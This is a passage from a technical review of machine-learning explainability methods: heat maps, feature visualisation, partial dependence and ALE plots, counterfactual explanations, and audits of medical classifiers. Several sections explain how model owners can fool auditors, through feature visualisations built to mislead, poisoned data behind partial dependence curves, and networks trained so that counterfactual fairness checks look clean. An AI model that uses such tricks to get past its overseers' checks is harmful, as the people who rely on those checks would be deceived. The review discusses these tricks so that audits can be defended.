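This is less damaging than it sounds, because the shift changes what a zero baseline means. Zero now stands for white instead of black, so the map compares the digit with a white picture and may well look different. If the baseline moves by the same amount as the pictures, integrated gradients gives the original map again. The danger is mainly to users who don't know the baseline, and few published maps mean much without it.

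Guided Backpropagation passes this test but fails the randomisation check, so neither test is enough alone. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose two requirements because there is normally no known right answer to compare a map with. A single method should first give consistent results across relevantly similar cases, and different methods should then agree with one another. Consistency comes first because several methods can agree and all be wrong.

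Comparing methods is sensible, but their agreement is good evidence only if the methods are independent, and many are not. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues cite a proof that, for a common type of network without added constants, one version of LRP and the DeepLift method are equivalent to gradient times input. An edge detector would also produce consistent maps, even though it ignores the model. Any consistency test therefore also needs a test that the map changes when the model does.

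### Cues that nobody suspects

Building a fault into the model is one way to get a known right answer. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to a new picture switched the answer to that class more than 85% of the time. The figure was under 10% for the sound models they used as a comparison.

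The researchers then compared the maps of tagged pictures with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. For faulty models that judged bone age from hand X-rays, three gradient-based methods scored between 0.65 and 0.67, and Guided Backpropagation scored 0.81. Maps for the sound models, which did not rely on the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps matched the ideal slightly better for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A bright tag on a map is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag. Guided Backpropagation probably did well because a printed tag is full of sharp edges. No method reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

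A user who does not suspect a tag may only look at pictures without one. On untagged hand X-rays, Guided Backpropagation gave similar maps for the faulty and the sound model (0.75). Plain gradient maps were less alike (0.37), so the fault left some trace. But a hospital with a single model has nothing to compare it with, and the difference would not point to a tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such methods can confirm a suspicion about a visible cue but cannot be relied on to raise one. Their trial with 200 people was more discouraging, because participants with heat maps did not clearly reject the faulty model even when they had been told about possible cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in response that some post-hoc methods may be able to detect unknown cues, and proposes a way to measure this.

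### Heat maps and radiologists

Doctors often want a heat map to point to the disease. Researchers using CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, measured how well seven heat-map methods did this. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a lung lesion, and three others marked the same X-rays to provide a human benchmark. The main measure was the area two markings share divided by the total area they cover. If each covers 100 squares and they share 50, the result is 50/150, or one third.

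Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the outlines was on average 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and 76% lower for lung lesions. It did worst on small or intricately shaped findings, as expected from its coarse grid. A map could also locate a finding badly even when the network detected it well. The network was very good at separating X-rays with and without support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, but the hottest point of the map fell on the device only about 36% of the time. However, Grad-CAM had better overlap than the second group of radiologists on two of the ten findings, and its maps tended to be better when the network was more confident.

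Later results vary with the task. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average overlap of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines on 912 lung scans, though the researchers were testing their own system. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed maps for 100 chest X-rays that the model had classified correctly. They judged that 93% of the maps focused at least partly on the lungs or chest, but that 9% highlighted irrelevant marks on the image.

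Overlap with a radiologist's outline measures how well a map locates disease. This is different from faithfulness, which is how accurately the map shows what the model relies on. The map of the horse photograph was valuable because it highlighted something other than the horse, so it would have scored close to zero against an outline of the horse. When a map misses a lung lesion, the mapping method may be at fault or the network may be using something else, and the overlap score can't be used to tell which.

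Even a heat map that highlights the right area does not show what in that area affected the output. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez reports an argument by Ghassemi and colleagues about a network that detects pneumonia. The hottest part of its map contains both useful and useless information, so a doctor has to guess what mattered, and her guess will probably follow what she already believed. For example, the network may have responded to the brightness, texture or outline of a patch of lung, or to a wire across it. The credit model has the same problem, since a large number beside "debt" does not show that the formula squares it.

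Some developers now acknowledge this limit. *EffAtt-LungNet*, which presents a model for classifying microscope images of lung tissue, states that its heat maps do not establish which features the model used. To find out, researchers would have to change one property of the highlighted area at a time, for example by smoothing the texture while keeping the outline, and see whether the model's score falls.

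## Synthetic images and effect plots

A heat map covers one picture, but developers also want to know how a model behaves in general. For image networks, feature visualisation produces a synthetic picture that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. For models that use tabular data, such as a lender's, effect plots show how the output changes as one input changes. Both methods summarise many cases in a single picture or curve, and most of their failures come from what the summary omits.

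### Drawing what a unit responds to

A unit's activation is the strength of the signal it sends. Feature visualisation searches for the picture that makes this as large as possible. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) gives the objective, in slightly fuller notation, as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ a(x)$$

where *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation when the network receives picture *x*. A program starts with random noise and calculates the gradient for every pixel, as it would for a gradient map. It then adds a small multiple of the gradient to the picture, runs the new picture through the network and repeats.

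In the nine-cell example from the previous section, the gradient is always 1 in the centre, 3 in the bottom-left corner and 0 elsewhere. Whatever noise the program starts from, the centre and the corner rise to the maximum brightness of 9, and the other seven cells never change. The finished picture scores 9 + 27 = 36 for "horse", more than the original's 30, but does not look like a horse. It still reveals the two cells that affect the score, and the method does not need a photograph.

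On a real network this simple search fails. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an influential article with examples from the image classifier GoogLeNet, reports that the search produces fine, meaningless patterns that the network still responds to strongly. This seems to happen partly because such networks shrink their grids of numbers between layers, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Training also does nothing to ensure that a network responds sensibly to inputs unlike any photograph.

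Researchers therefore use regularisation, which means extra terms or steps that favour more natural pictures. *SALVE* (2025) combines the usual ingredients, and its program maximises something of the form

$$a(x) - \lambda_1\lVert x\rVert_2^2 - \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

The second term penalises large pixel values. TV(*x*), the total variation, sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises speckle. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of each penalty. The program also transforms the picture at random before each step. If it shifts the picture slightly, for example, only patterns that still work after the shift can grow.

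Regularisation makes the picture depend on more than the unit. A penalty on speckle also discourages real edges. A stronger approach allows only pictures that a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, could make. The results look much better, but *Feature Visualization* warns that nobody may be able to tell which parts came from the network under study and which from the generator. Researchers still use generators. *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion to make preferred images for both artificial and biological networks. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which studies image generators themselves, starts its search from a plausible picture produced by the generator.

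The argument for using synthetic images to study a unit is that they separate what causes it to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. Searching a collection of photographs for those that most activate the unit would be much simpler, but if the unit responds to dogs' eyes, its top photographs will also contain noses and ears.

A single synthetic picture can also mislead. In one example from *Feature Visualization*, a picture suggested that a unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When the program had to produce several different pictures, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to fur instead. The photographs that activated the unit most strongly supported this, since they included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

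### Whether the pictures help people predict

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested these synthetic pictures on people. Participants saw pictures that activated a GoogLeNet unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With example photographs instead of synthetic pictures, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. Only ten people took part, but a second experiment with 23 people found a larger gap, 72% against 91%. Experts on image networks did no better than lay people.

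The result also holds for other networks. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. Example photographs helped more than synthetic pictures in every network they tested with both. The task was about as easy as they could make it, because the two test photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range. When they used slightly less extreme test photographs in two networks, scores with example photographs dropped sharply and scores with synthetic pictures fell close to chance.

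Even the better scores may be inflated. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the activation range, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for the other, because they could still see the weakly activating examples and rule out whichever test photograph resembled them. This shortcut does not fully explain why people did better with photographs than with synthetic pictures. When Borowski and colleagues showed only one strongly activating picture and no weak ones, people scored 73% with a photograph and about 65% with a synthetic picture.

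These experiments test whether people can recognise what a unit responds to, but the main claim for synthetic pictures is that they isolate the causes of that response. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a different square covered, and had to say which copy still activated the unit more. They were right 67% of the time with synthetic pictures, 66–67% with photographs and other kinds of example, and 60% with no examples. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden scored 63%. The synthetic pictures therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did, which is strong evidence against the claim.

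People may not notice how little they have understood. In a new test, Colin and colleagues showed participants a synthetic picture, nine photographs and matching heat maps for one feature of a network. Some participants clicked where they thought the feature would respond in a new photograph, and others described it in words and rated their confidence. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, but of the six networks tested, it had the least accurate clicks and the least agreement between different people's descriptions.

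### Pictures unrelated to normal behaviour

The pictures themselves can be wrong, although the low scores might only mean that people read them badly. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) describes networks built to produce misleading pictures. In one network, a unit responded to feathers in photographs, but visualising it produced a picture of a doughnut. This works because the noisy images generated during a visualisation search are easy to tell apart from photographs. An added detector did so with 99.5% accuracy, and its output determined how the unit behaved. Altering every unit in the last layer this way reduced the network's accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, the researchers made all 512 units in one layer produce nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy.

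Most developers have no reason to sabotage their own networks, so a second test, on an unaltered network, matters more. If a synthetic picture for "cat" captures how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. In about the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were no more similar to those for cat photographs than the activations for photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That is a little too strong if it means that the pictures carry no information about photographs, since people who used them predicted better than chance. But the result is a good reason not to treat the picture as a record of the steps by which a network recognises a cat.

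There is also a mathematical limit on how well a unit's extreme inputs can predict its activation. Suppose the activation ranges from 0 to 1. Somebody who always guesses 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing exactly which inputs give the highest and lowest activations cannot improve on that guarantee, because any method of predicting from those two inputs will be wrong by at least 0.5 for some network with the same extremes. For example, two units may respond most strongly to the same dog picture, while one responds almost as strongly to every animal and the other hardly responds to anything else. This is a worst-case result, and many real units may be easier to predict, but a user cannot tell from the picture alone whether a given unit is one of them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such pictures to suggest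 ideas, not to confirm them, and always looking at photographs too.

Photographs are a useful but imperfect check on synthetic pictures. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) changed a network's synthetic pictures without changing its architecture, but the photographs that most activated the unit revealed the manipulation. However, *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023) showed that a network's owner can also manipulate the choice of photographs. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) manipulated the pictures and the choice of photographs together in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*. An auditor who gets a network from an interested party should therefore also edit some photographs and record how the output changes.

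*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tries to repair the method by adjusting a picture until the activity inside the network has a similar distribution to the activity that real photographs produce, instead of seeking the highest activation. CLIP, a separate model, correctly classified 67% of the resulting pictures from one network, compared with 13% for a leading earlier method and 69% for real photographs. In a trial with 58 people, participants' descriptions of the pictures also came closer to the right label.

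The pictures are much more recognisable, but this is partly because the method copies statistics from photographs of the class. A network that recognised horses by a source tag might therefore still produce a picture of a recognisable horse. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by giving more weight to activity that seems relevant to the unit. They estimate relevance with LRP, so that method's weaknesses may affect the pictures.

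### Curves for models that use tables

In a table, each column has a meaning, so a curve can show how the output depends on one of them. The most popular kind is the partial dependence plot, which Friedman introduced in 2001. To draw one for debt, a program sets every applicant's debt to, say, 5 thousand, leaves everything else as it was and averages the model's scores. It then does the same for 10 thousand, and so on. As Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, writes it for two features and *n* cases,

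$$\mathrm{PD}(x_1) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_1, x_{i,2})$$

Here *f* is the model's output and $x_{i,2}$ is the second feature's real value in case *i*. For the invented credit model, if the average income is 40 thousand, the curve is at 10 for no debt, 0 for a debt of 10 thousand and −30 for 20 thousand. The curve shows the bend that someone who tried only small debts would miss.

An individual conditional expectation plot, which Goldstein and colleagues proposed in 2014, leaves out the averaging and draws a separate curve for each case:

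$$\mathrm{ICE}_i(x_1) = f(x_1, x_{i,2})$$

The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. In the credit model, income only moves an applicant's curve up or down, so all the curves have the same shape and the average represents them well.

The average misleads when the effect of one feature depends on another. Take the model $f = x_1 x_2$, where $x_2$ is −1 in half the cases and +1 in the other half, whatever the value of $x_1$. Then

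$$\mathrm{PD}(x_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1)(+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1)(-1) = 0$$

Raising $x_1$ by 1 always changes the output by 1, but the average curve is flat because the change is upwards in half the cases and downwards in the rest. The individual curves show both effects, with half of them forming a rising line and half a falling one. A medical model in which a drug helped half the patients and harmed the other half equally would give the same flat average.

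### Averaging over people who do not exist

When features are correlated, partial dependence can also average in scores for combinations of features that don't occur in the data. Suppose a lender's only customers are Ann, who earns 20 thousand and owes 2 thousand, and Bob, who earns 100 thousand and owes 30 thousand. At a debt of 30 thousand, the curve averages Bob's real score of −20 with a score of −100 for a nonexistent customer who has Ann's income and Bob's debt. This is harmless here because the credit formula is the same everywhere, but a model fitted to data would have had no examples of such customers, so its output for them may be arbitrary.

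Apley demonstrated this problem with 200 generated cases in which two features were nearly equal and the correct output was $x_1 + x_2^2$. He fitted a decision tree, which splits the cases into small groups and gives each group one value. For small values of $x_1$, the partial dependence curve was much too high because it included combinations of a small $x_1$ and a large $x_2$, which did not occur in the data. When he repeated the exercise 50 times with neural networks and slightly noisy outputs, many of the curves were too inaccurate to be much use.

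Averaging instead only over real cases near each value gives a curve that mixes the effects of debt and income. Ann scores −10.4 and Bob, who has 28 thousand more debt, scores −20, so the extra debt would seem to lower the score by only 9.6 points. It actually lowers the score by 89.6 points, but Bob's higher income offsets most of the drop.

Apley's solution, accumulated local effects (ALE), is to average changes in the output instead of the output itself. A program divides the range of debts into narrow intervals. For each applicant in an interval, it calculates the score with a debt at the top of the interval and subtracts the score with a debt at the bottom, leaving income alone. It averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right:

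$$\mathrm{ALE}(x_1) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x_1)} \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in N_k}\big[f(z_k, x_{i,2}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,2})\big] - c$$

Interval $N_k$ runs from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$ and contains $n_k$ cases, $k(x_1)$ is the interval that contains $x_1$, and the constant *c* centres the curve on zero. For Bob, a debt interval from 28 to 30 thousand gives (784 − 900)/10 = −11.6, and his income cancels out. Each person's debt changes only a little, so the model mostly receives cases similar to real ones. In Apley's tests these curves stayed close to the truth. Partial dependence with 50 points on the curve needs 25 times as many runs of the model. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which presents a rule-based prediction method, uses ALE with 20 intervals for each continuous feature.

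Opposite effects can cancel out in ALE too. In the example $f = x_1 x_2$, a small increase in $x_1$ changes the output in proportion to $x_2$, which averages zero, so the ALE curve is also flat. The two methods can give different curves when the features are correlated. Suppose $x_1$ is positive as often as negative, and $x_2$ is always +1 when $x_1$ is positive and −1 when it is negative. For real cases the output is then $|x_1|$. The ALE curve shows this V shape, while partial dependence remains flat. Apley discusses a similar case and thinks neither curve should be read alone when features interact so strongly. He recommends also plotting the pair's joint effect.

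Feature importance scores raise the same difficulty. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that when features are highly correlated, scores that ignore the correlation often differ drastically from scores that account for it.

A partial dependence curve also depends on the data used to draw it, so a dishonest owner can change the curve without changing the model. *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (2021) attacks the method by altering the data. The same can be done on a small scale with $f = x_1 x_2$ and the original, uncorrelated data. If somebody deletes two of every three cases in which $x_2$ is −1, then $x_2$ is +1 in three quarters of the remaining cases, and the curve becomes 0.75$x_1$ − 0.25$x_1$ = 0.5$x_1$, which now rises steadily. The individual curves would still include both rising and falling lines, but only because some cases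 of each kind remain. An auditor is safer drawing the curves from data that the model's owner did not supply.

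## How counterfactual probes work

Effect plots average over many cases, but a person refused a loan usually wants to know about their own. A counterfactual probe searches for a changed version of that person's application, called a counterfactual, that the lender would have approved. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the method for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a bank refuses a customer a loan because her income is £30,000, and would have offered it if her income had been £45,000. The customer can understand this without knowing anything about the bank's model. Wachter and colleagues hoped that such statements would also help people contest decisions and obtain better ones.

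### The search

Let *x* be the applicant's real data, *f*(*x*) the model's output and *y*′ the output she wants. Wachter and colleagues look for the changed input *x*′ that minimises

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term is the squared gap between the output for *x*′ and the output she wants. The second, *d*(*x*, *x*′), is the distance between her real data and the changed data. The number λ sets how much the gap matters compared with the distance. Training a network involves a similar search, but it adjusts the weights, while this search keeps them fixed and changes the input.

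In the invented credit model, the applicant with an income of 40 thousand and a debt of 20 thousand scores −30, and the lowest score the lender approves is 0. Suppose only the debt can change, and each thousand cut adds 1 to the total. If λ is 0.001, leaving the application alone gives a total of 0.001 × 900 = 0.9, while cutting the debt by 10 thousand gives 10, so the program changes nothing. If λ is 1, leaving it alone gives 900, and the best choice is a cut of about 9.88 thousand, which brings the score to −0.25, just short of approval. Wachter and colleagues therefore keep raising λ until the output is close enough to the target. As λ grows, the cut approaches 10 thousand.

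A program usually searches for the minimum by taking small steps that each lower the total. It may stop at a point where no small step lowers the total further, even though a lower total exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random points and keep the best result. They suggest offering the others as alternative counterfactuals.

### What counts as near

Cutting the applicant's debt by 10 thousand brings her score to exactly 0, and so does raising her income by 30 thousand. If a thousand of debt and a thousand of income count equally, the debt cut is nearer, at a distance of 10 against 30. If a thousand of debt counts four times as much, the debt cut is at a distance of 40 and the income rise is nearer. If it counts three times as much, both changes are at a distance of 30, but combining a debt cut of 5 thousand with an income rise of 12.5 thousand is nearer,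 at 27.5. The lender's formula is the same in all three cases, so the nearest change differs only because distance is measured differently.

Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature *k* varies between people. Suppose a lender has five customers with debts of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 30 thousand. The middle debt is 5, the gaps from it are 3, 1, 0, 1 and 25, and the middle gap is 1, so the MAD is 1. If their incomes are 20, 30, 34, 38 and 100 thousand, the same steps give a MAD of 4. A change of one thousand in debt then counts four times as much as the same change in income, and the nearest change is the rise in income.

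Using middle values stops one very unusual customer from distorting the scale, but it also makes the applicant's answer depend on the lender's other customers. If debts varied as much as incomes did, her answer would be about her debt instead. The distance also treats features that vary a lot between people as easy to change. This is often wrong, since adults can't change their height even though it varies a lot between them.

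This formula adds up absolute differences, which tends to concentrate the change in a few features and makes the answer easier to communicate. Squaring the differences instead spreads the change across more features. With both features weighted equally, the nearest change for the applicant by squared distance is roughly 8.4 thousand less debt and 3.6 thousand more income.

Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance matters with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would make each prediction exactly average. One student had a grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and an above-average prediction. With plain squared distance, the answer was an impossible grade average of −1.6. Adjusting for how much each feature varies gave a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score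 of 33.1. With the distance they recommend, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

Philosophers faced this difficulty long before computer scientists did. David Lewis held that "if S had happened, Q would have happened" is true when Q happens in the most similar possible world to ours where S happens. Freiesleben (2020) notes in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that Lewis admitted the vague notion of similarity was his theory's weak spot.

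### Several answers instead of one

The nearest change may be useless to the person who hears about it, because it may involve something she cannot alter. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore search for several different counterfactuals at once. Their program, DiCE, minimises

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{loss}(f(c_i), y') + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(c_i, c_j)}$$

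where $c_1$ to $c_k$ are the counterfactuals. The first two terms play the same roles as in the earlier formula. However, the loss is zero once the output is safely past the threshold, so the program does not exaggerate the change.

The last term rewards variety. For two counterfactuals a distance *d* apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + *d*)², which is 0 if they are identical. In the credit model, "10 thousand less debt" and "10 thousand less debt and one thousand more income" are 1 apart, which gives 0.75. "10 thousand less debt" and "30 thousand more income" are 40 apart, which gives almost 1.

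DiCE can then adjust the answers so that they change fewer features. It restores numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, one at a time, as long as the decision stays favourable. Users can also limit a feature's range or forbid any change to it.

On four datasets, nearly all of DiCE's suggestions were distinct and produced the desired output. For one set of loans, its suggestions were up to eleven times as varied as those of simpler methods, but the added variety meant that they were further from the original case. Some were also odd. For a model trained on 1994 US census data, several suggested ways to reach a higher income included getting married, because married people in the data earned more. Mothilal and colleagues propose a filter based on known causes and effects to remove impossible combinations, such as gaining a degree while getting younger. Another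 suggestion was that a defendant would have been granted bail if they had been white. The defendant could not act on this, but it would alert an auditor to possible racial bias.

*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) lists DiCE among current tools, along with CFNOW, which first finds any input change that alters the model's prediction and then tries to improve it.

### What one probe establishes

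Anyone who can submit an application with an income of 40 thousand and a debt of 10 thousand can check that the lender approves it. Mothilal and colleagues therefore describe counterfactuals as always truthful about the model, whereas a surrogate only approximates it. However, a counterfactual is true only of the model. Wachter and colleagues compare this to a person who trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. It is true that she would not trust him if he had another star sign, although star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

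A counterfactual does not explain why the output changes. Suppose a second lender computes the score as *I* − 3*D* − 10, without squaring the debt. The applicant would still score −30, and she would still reach exactly 0 with 10 thousand less debt or 30 thousand more income, so she cannot work out from those two facts which formula her lender uses. The formulas can give different scores for other people. For example, somebody who earns 20 thousand and owes nothing scores −10 with the first lender and 10 with the second.

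The law school network shows the same gap. For two black students, the nearest counterfactuals included being white, so the predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for three white students left race unchanged. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

Páez argues that these probes are not based on genuine counterfactuals. In his view, working out what would have happened requires laws or a full causal model, which determine what else would have changed and what could not have. Most probes instead treat the inputs as independent, so he considers them mere tinkering, which shows people how to change the output but not why it changes. A real applicant might pay off 10 thousand of debt by selling her van and then lose 5 thousand a year in income from deliveries. Her score would be −5, and the lender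 would still refuse her.

Philosophers who hold an interventionist view of causation, such as James Woodward, have a good reply to Páez's objection, which is that experimenters find out what depends on what by changing one thing while holding the rest fixed. Typing a smaller debt into a form does not change the figure in the income box, so the two are independent as inputs to the program. Wachter and colleagues add that independence is a sensible assumption for someone checking her file for mistakes, since an error in one figure need not affect another. Páez also distinguishes the causes of a model's output from causes in the outside world. His objection is strong when counterfactuals are used as advice, but much weaker when they are used as experiments on a model.

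He is right that a single experiment does not reveal a pattern, and he quotes Buijsman's view that a counterfactual helps only when it suggests a reasonable generalisation. A series of probes can supply such a generalisation. The first lender's highest acceptable debt is 10 thousand at an income of 40 thousand, 20 thousand at 70 thousand, and 30 thousand at 120 thousand. The second lender would accept about 36.7 thousand at an income of 120 thousand, so the third probe rules out the second lender's formula. Like tinkering in general, probing becomes impractical when a model has many inputs.

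### Adversarial examples and stray pockets

Attackers can use the same search to fool a model. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a model give a wrong answer. In a well-known case, an image classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. Wachter and colleagues call such an alteration "a counterfactual by a different name", but note that standard attacks make tiny changes to many pixels and produce images slightly unlike any real one.

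Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as formally equivalent. They think counterfactuals seem more explanatory only because people can interpret features such as income, but not single pixels. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating them are equivalent, and prove limits on how far apart their results can be.

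Freiesleben replies that an adversarial example has to be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. A model that classified handwritten digits perfectly would still have counterfactuals, such as the 9 that most resembles a given 3, but it would have no adversarial examples. He also requires a counterfactual to be as close as possible to the original input, because a larger change may include irrelevant features. If a counterfactual also changed the applicant's gender when that made no difference, she might wrongly blame her gender for the decision.

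The distinction is sound, but it does not make plain searches on photographs more useful. Freiesleben explains that the training pictures occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pictures. The nearest input with a different label therefore probably lies where the model is unreliable, and the search will usually return a picture that the model misclassifies.

Whether such a mistake is useful depends on who wants the explanation. Freiesleben imagines an applicant who gets a loan by declaring two more pets than she has. The bank would benefit from learning that its model counts pets, but this would hardly help an honest applicant understand what was wrong with her finances.

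Similar accidents occur with tabular data. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) trained a simple model on artificial data with two classes, red and blue. It classified 98% of new cases correctly, but its blue region contained a small red pocket with no red training examples. A counterfactual search that started nearby could land in this pocket. A lender's model might approve applicants who owe between 14.2 and 14.3 thousand because of a quirk from fitting. It would then be true to tell a rejected applicant that the model would have approved them if they had owed 14.25 thousand.

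Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path joins it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing into another class. To test for unjustified ones, they generate many points around a case, select those the model assigns to the other class and link close neighbours into chains. A chain that does not connect to a correctly classified training example of that class indicates an isolated region where counterfactuals would be unjustified. They found a high risk of unjustified counterfactuals on several datasets, and most existing methods did not distinguish them from justified ones. The test requires the training data, which outsiders rarely have.

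### Models trained to pass an audit

Auditors can check a model for unfairness by using counterfactuals to compare how far members of two groups would have to change to get a good outcome. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* how a model's owner could cheat this check. They trained neural networks for which these distances looked similar for both groups, but became much shorter for one group after a small, fixed change to its members' data. In a loan example, changing a man's age by half a year led the counterfactual search to a much easier route to approval.

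The trick exploits searches that reduce an objective step by step. Training shapes the network so that a search from the real data stops at a distant local minimum, while a search from slightly altered data finds a nearby one. An owner who knows the alteration can apply it to favoured customers' data.

One of the networks predicted violent crime in US communities from 99 features. With Wachter's method, the average distance to a low-risk prediction was 35.7 for mostly black communities and 35.3 for the others, so an auditor would have seen almost no difference. The small alteration cut the distance for the other communities to 1.8, a factor of about 20. With three other methods, including DiCE, the distance shrank by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5. On German credit data, with only seven features in the search, the factor was about 2 for all four methods. The rigged networks were at most 3.3 percentage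 points less accurate than normal ones, so their accuracy would not have revealed the rigging.

The changes that the auditor's search found would still have worked, but the comparison between groups depends on the false claim that no smaller change would have. An outsider can confirm with one query that a change works, but cannot try every smaller change when there are 99 features.

Slack and colleagues tried several defences. One was to start the search somewhere other than the real data, and the best starting point they tried was the data with random noise added. The alteration then shortened the distance by a factor of only 1.2, although the rigged network's accuracy also fell to 75%. Searching over fewer features also weakened the attack, with little loss of accuracy. Smaller networks weakened it too, but cutting the parameters to a quarter lowered accuracy from 80% to 72%. The attack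 also assumes that the owner knows which search the auditor will use, and Slack and colleagues leave open whether it would work against a different one. Auditors should therefore keep their exact method private until the model can no longer be changed.

### An audit of skin-cancer classifiers

The most thorough use of counterfactual images so far is in dermatology. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five programs that classify pictures of skin lesions. Two were phone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The others were ModelDerm, an academic program; DeepDerm, a reproduction of a famous one; and a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition. They studied how the programs distinguished melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes such as moles. The journal version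 is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023).

Heat maps work poorly for this task because many of the signs dermatologists look for overlap or spread across the whole picture. DeGrave and colleagues instead trained image generators, one for each program on each of two picture collections. Each generator turned a real picture into two versions, one that the program would call benign and one that it would call malignant. Training favoured pictures that looked realistic, produced the intended output, and could be roughly turned back into the original by the generator. Requiring realism makes meaningless adversarial speckle unlikely. An earlier form of the technique could also change features that did not affect the program's output, so the researchers revised the training to discourage this.

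They compared the benign and malignant versions with each other instead of with the original, because any systematic quirk of the generator would probably appear in both. After discarding failed and visibly flawed pictures, they kept versions of 92 ordinary photographs and 100 pictures taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. Two dermatologists viewed the pairs in random order, without knowing which version was meant to be malignant, and recorded which looked more like melanoma and what differed.

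They noted a difference in how dark the lesion was in most pairs, more often than any other difference. Nearly all the programs treated a darker lesion as more suspicious, as dermatologists do. The exception was ModelDerm on dermatoscope pictures, which its developers had not used in training. Some programs also responded to other recognised signs of melanoma, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion.

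Other cues had little or no medical basis. Hair on the surrounding skin usually made the programs rate dermatoscope pictures as more benign, but it could make them rate ordinary photographs as more malignant. Roxana Daneshjou, a senior author of the study, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a training set might happen to contain many melanomas on hairy skin. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as a melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves.

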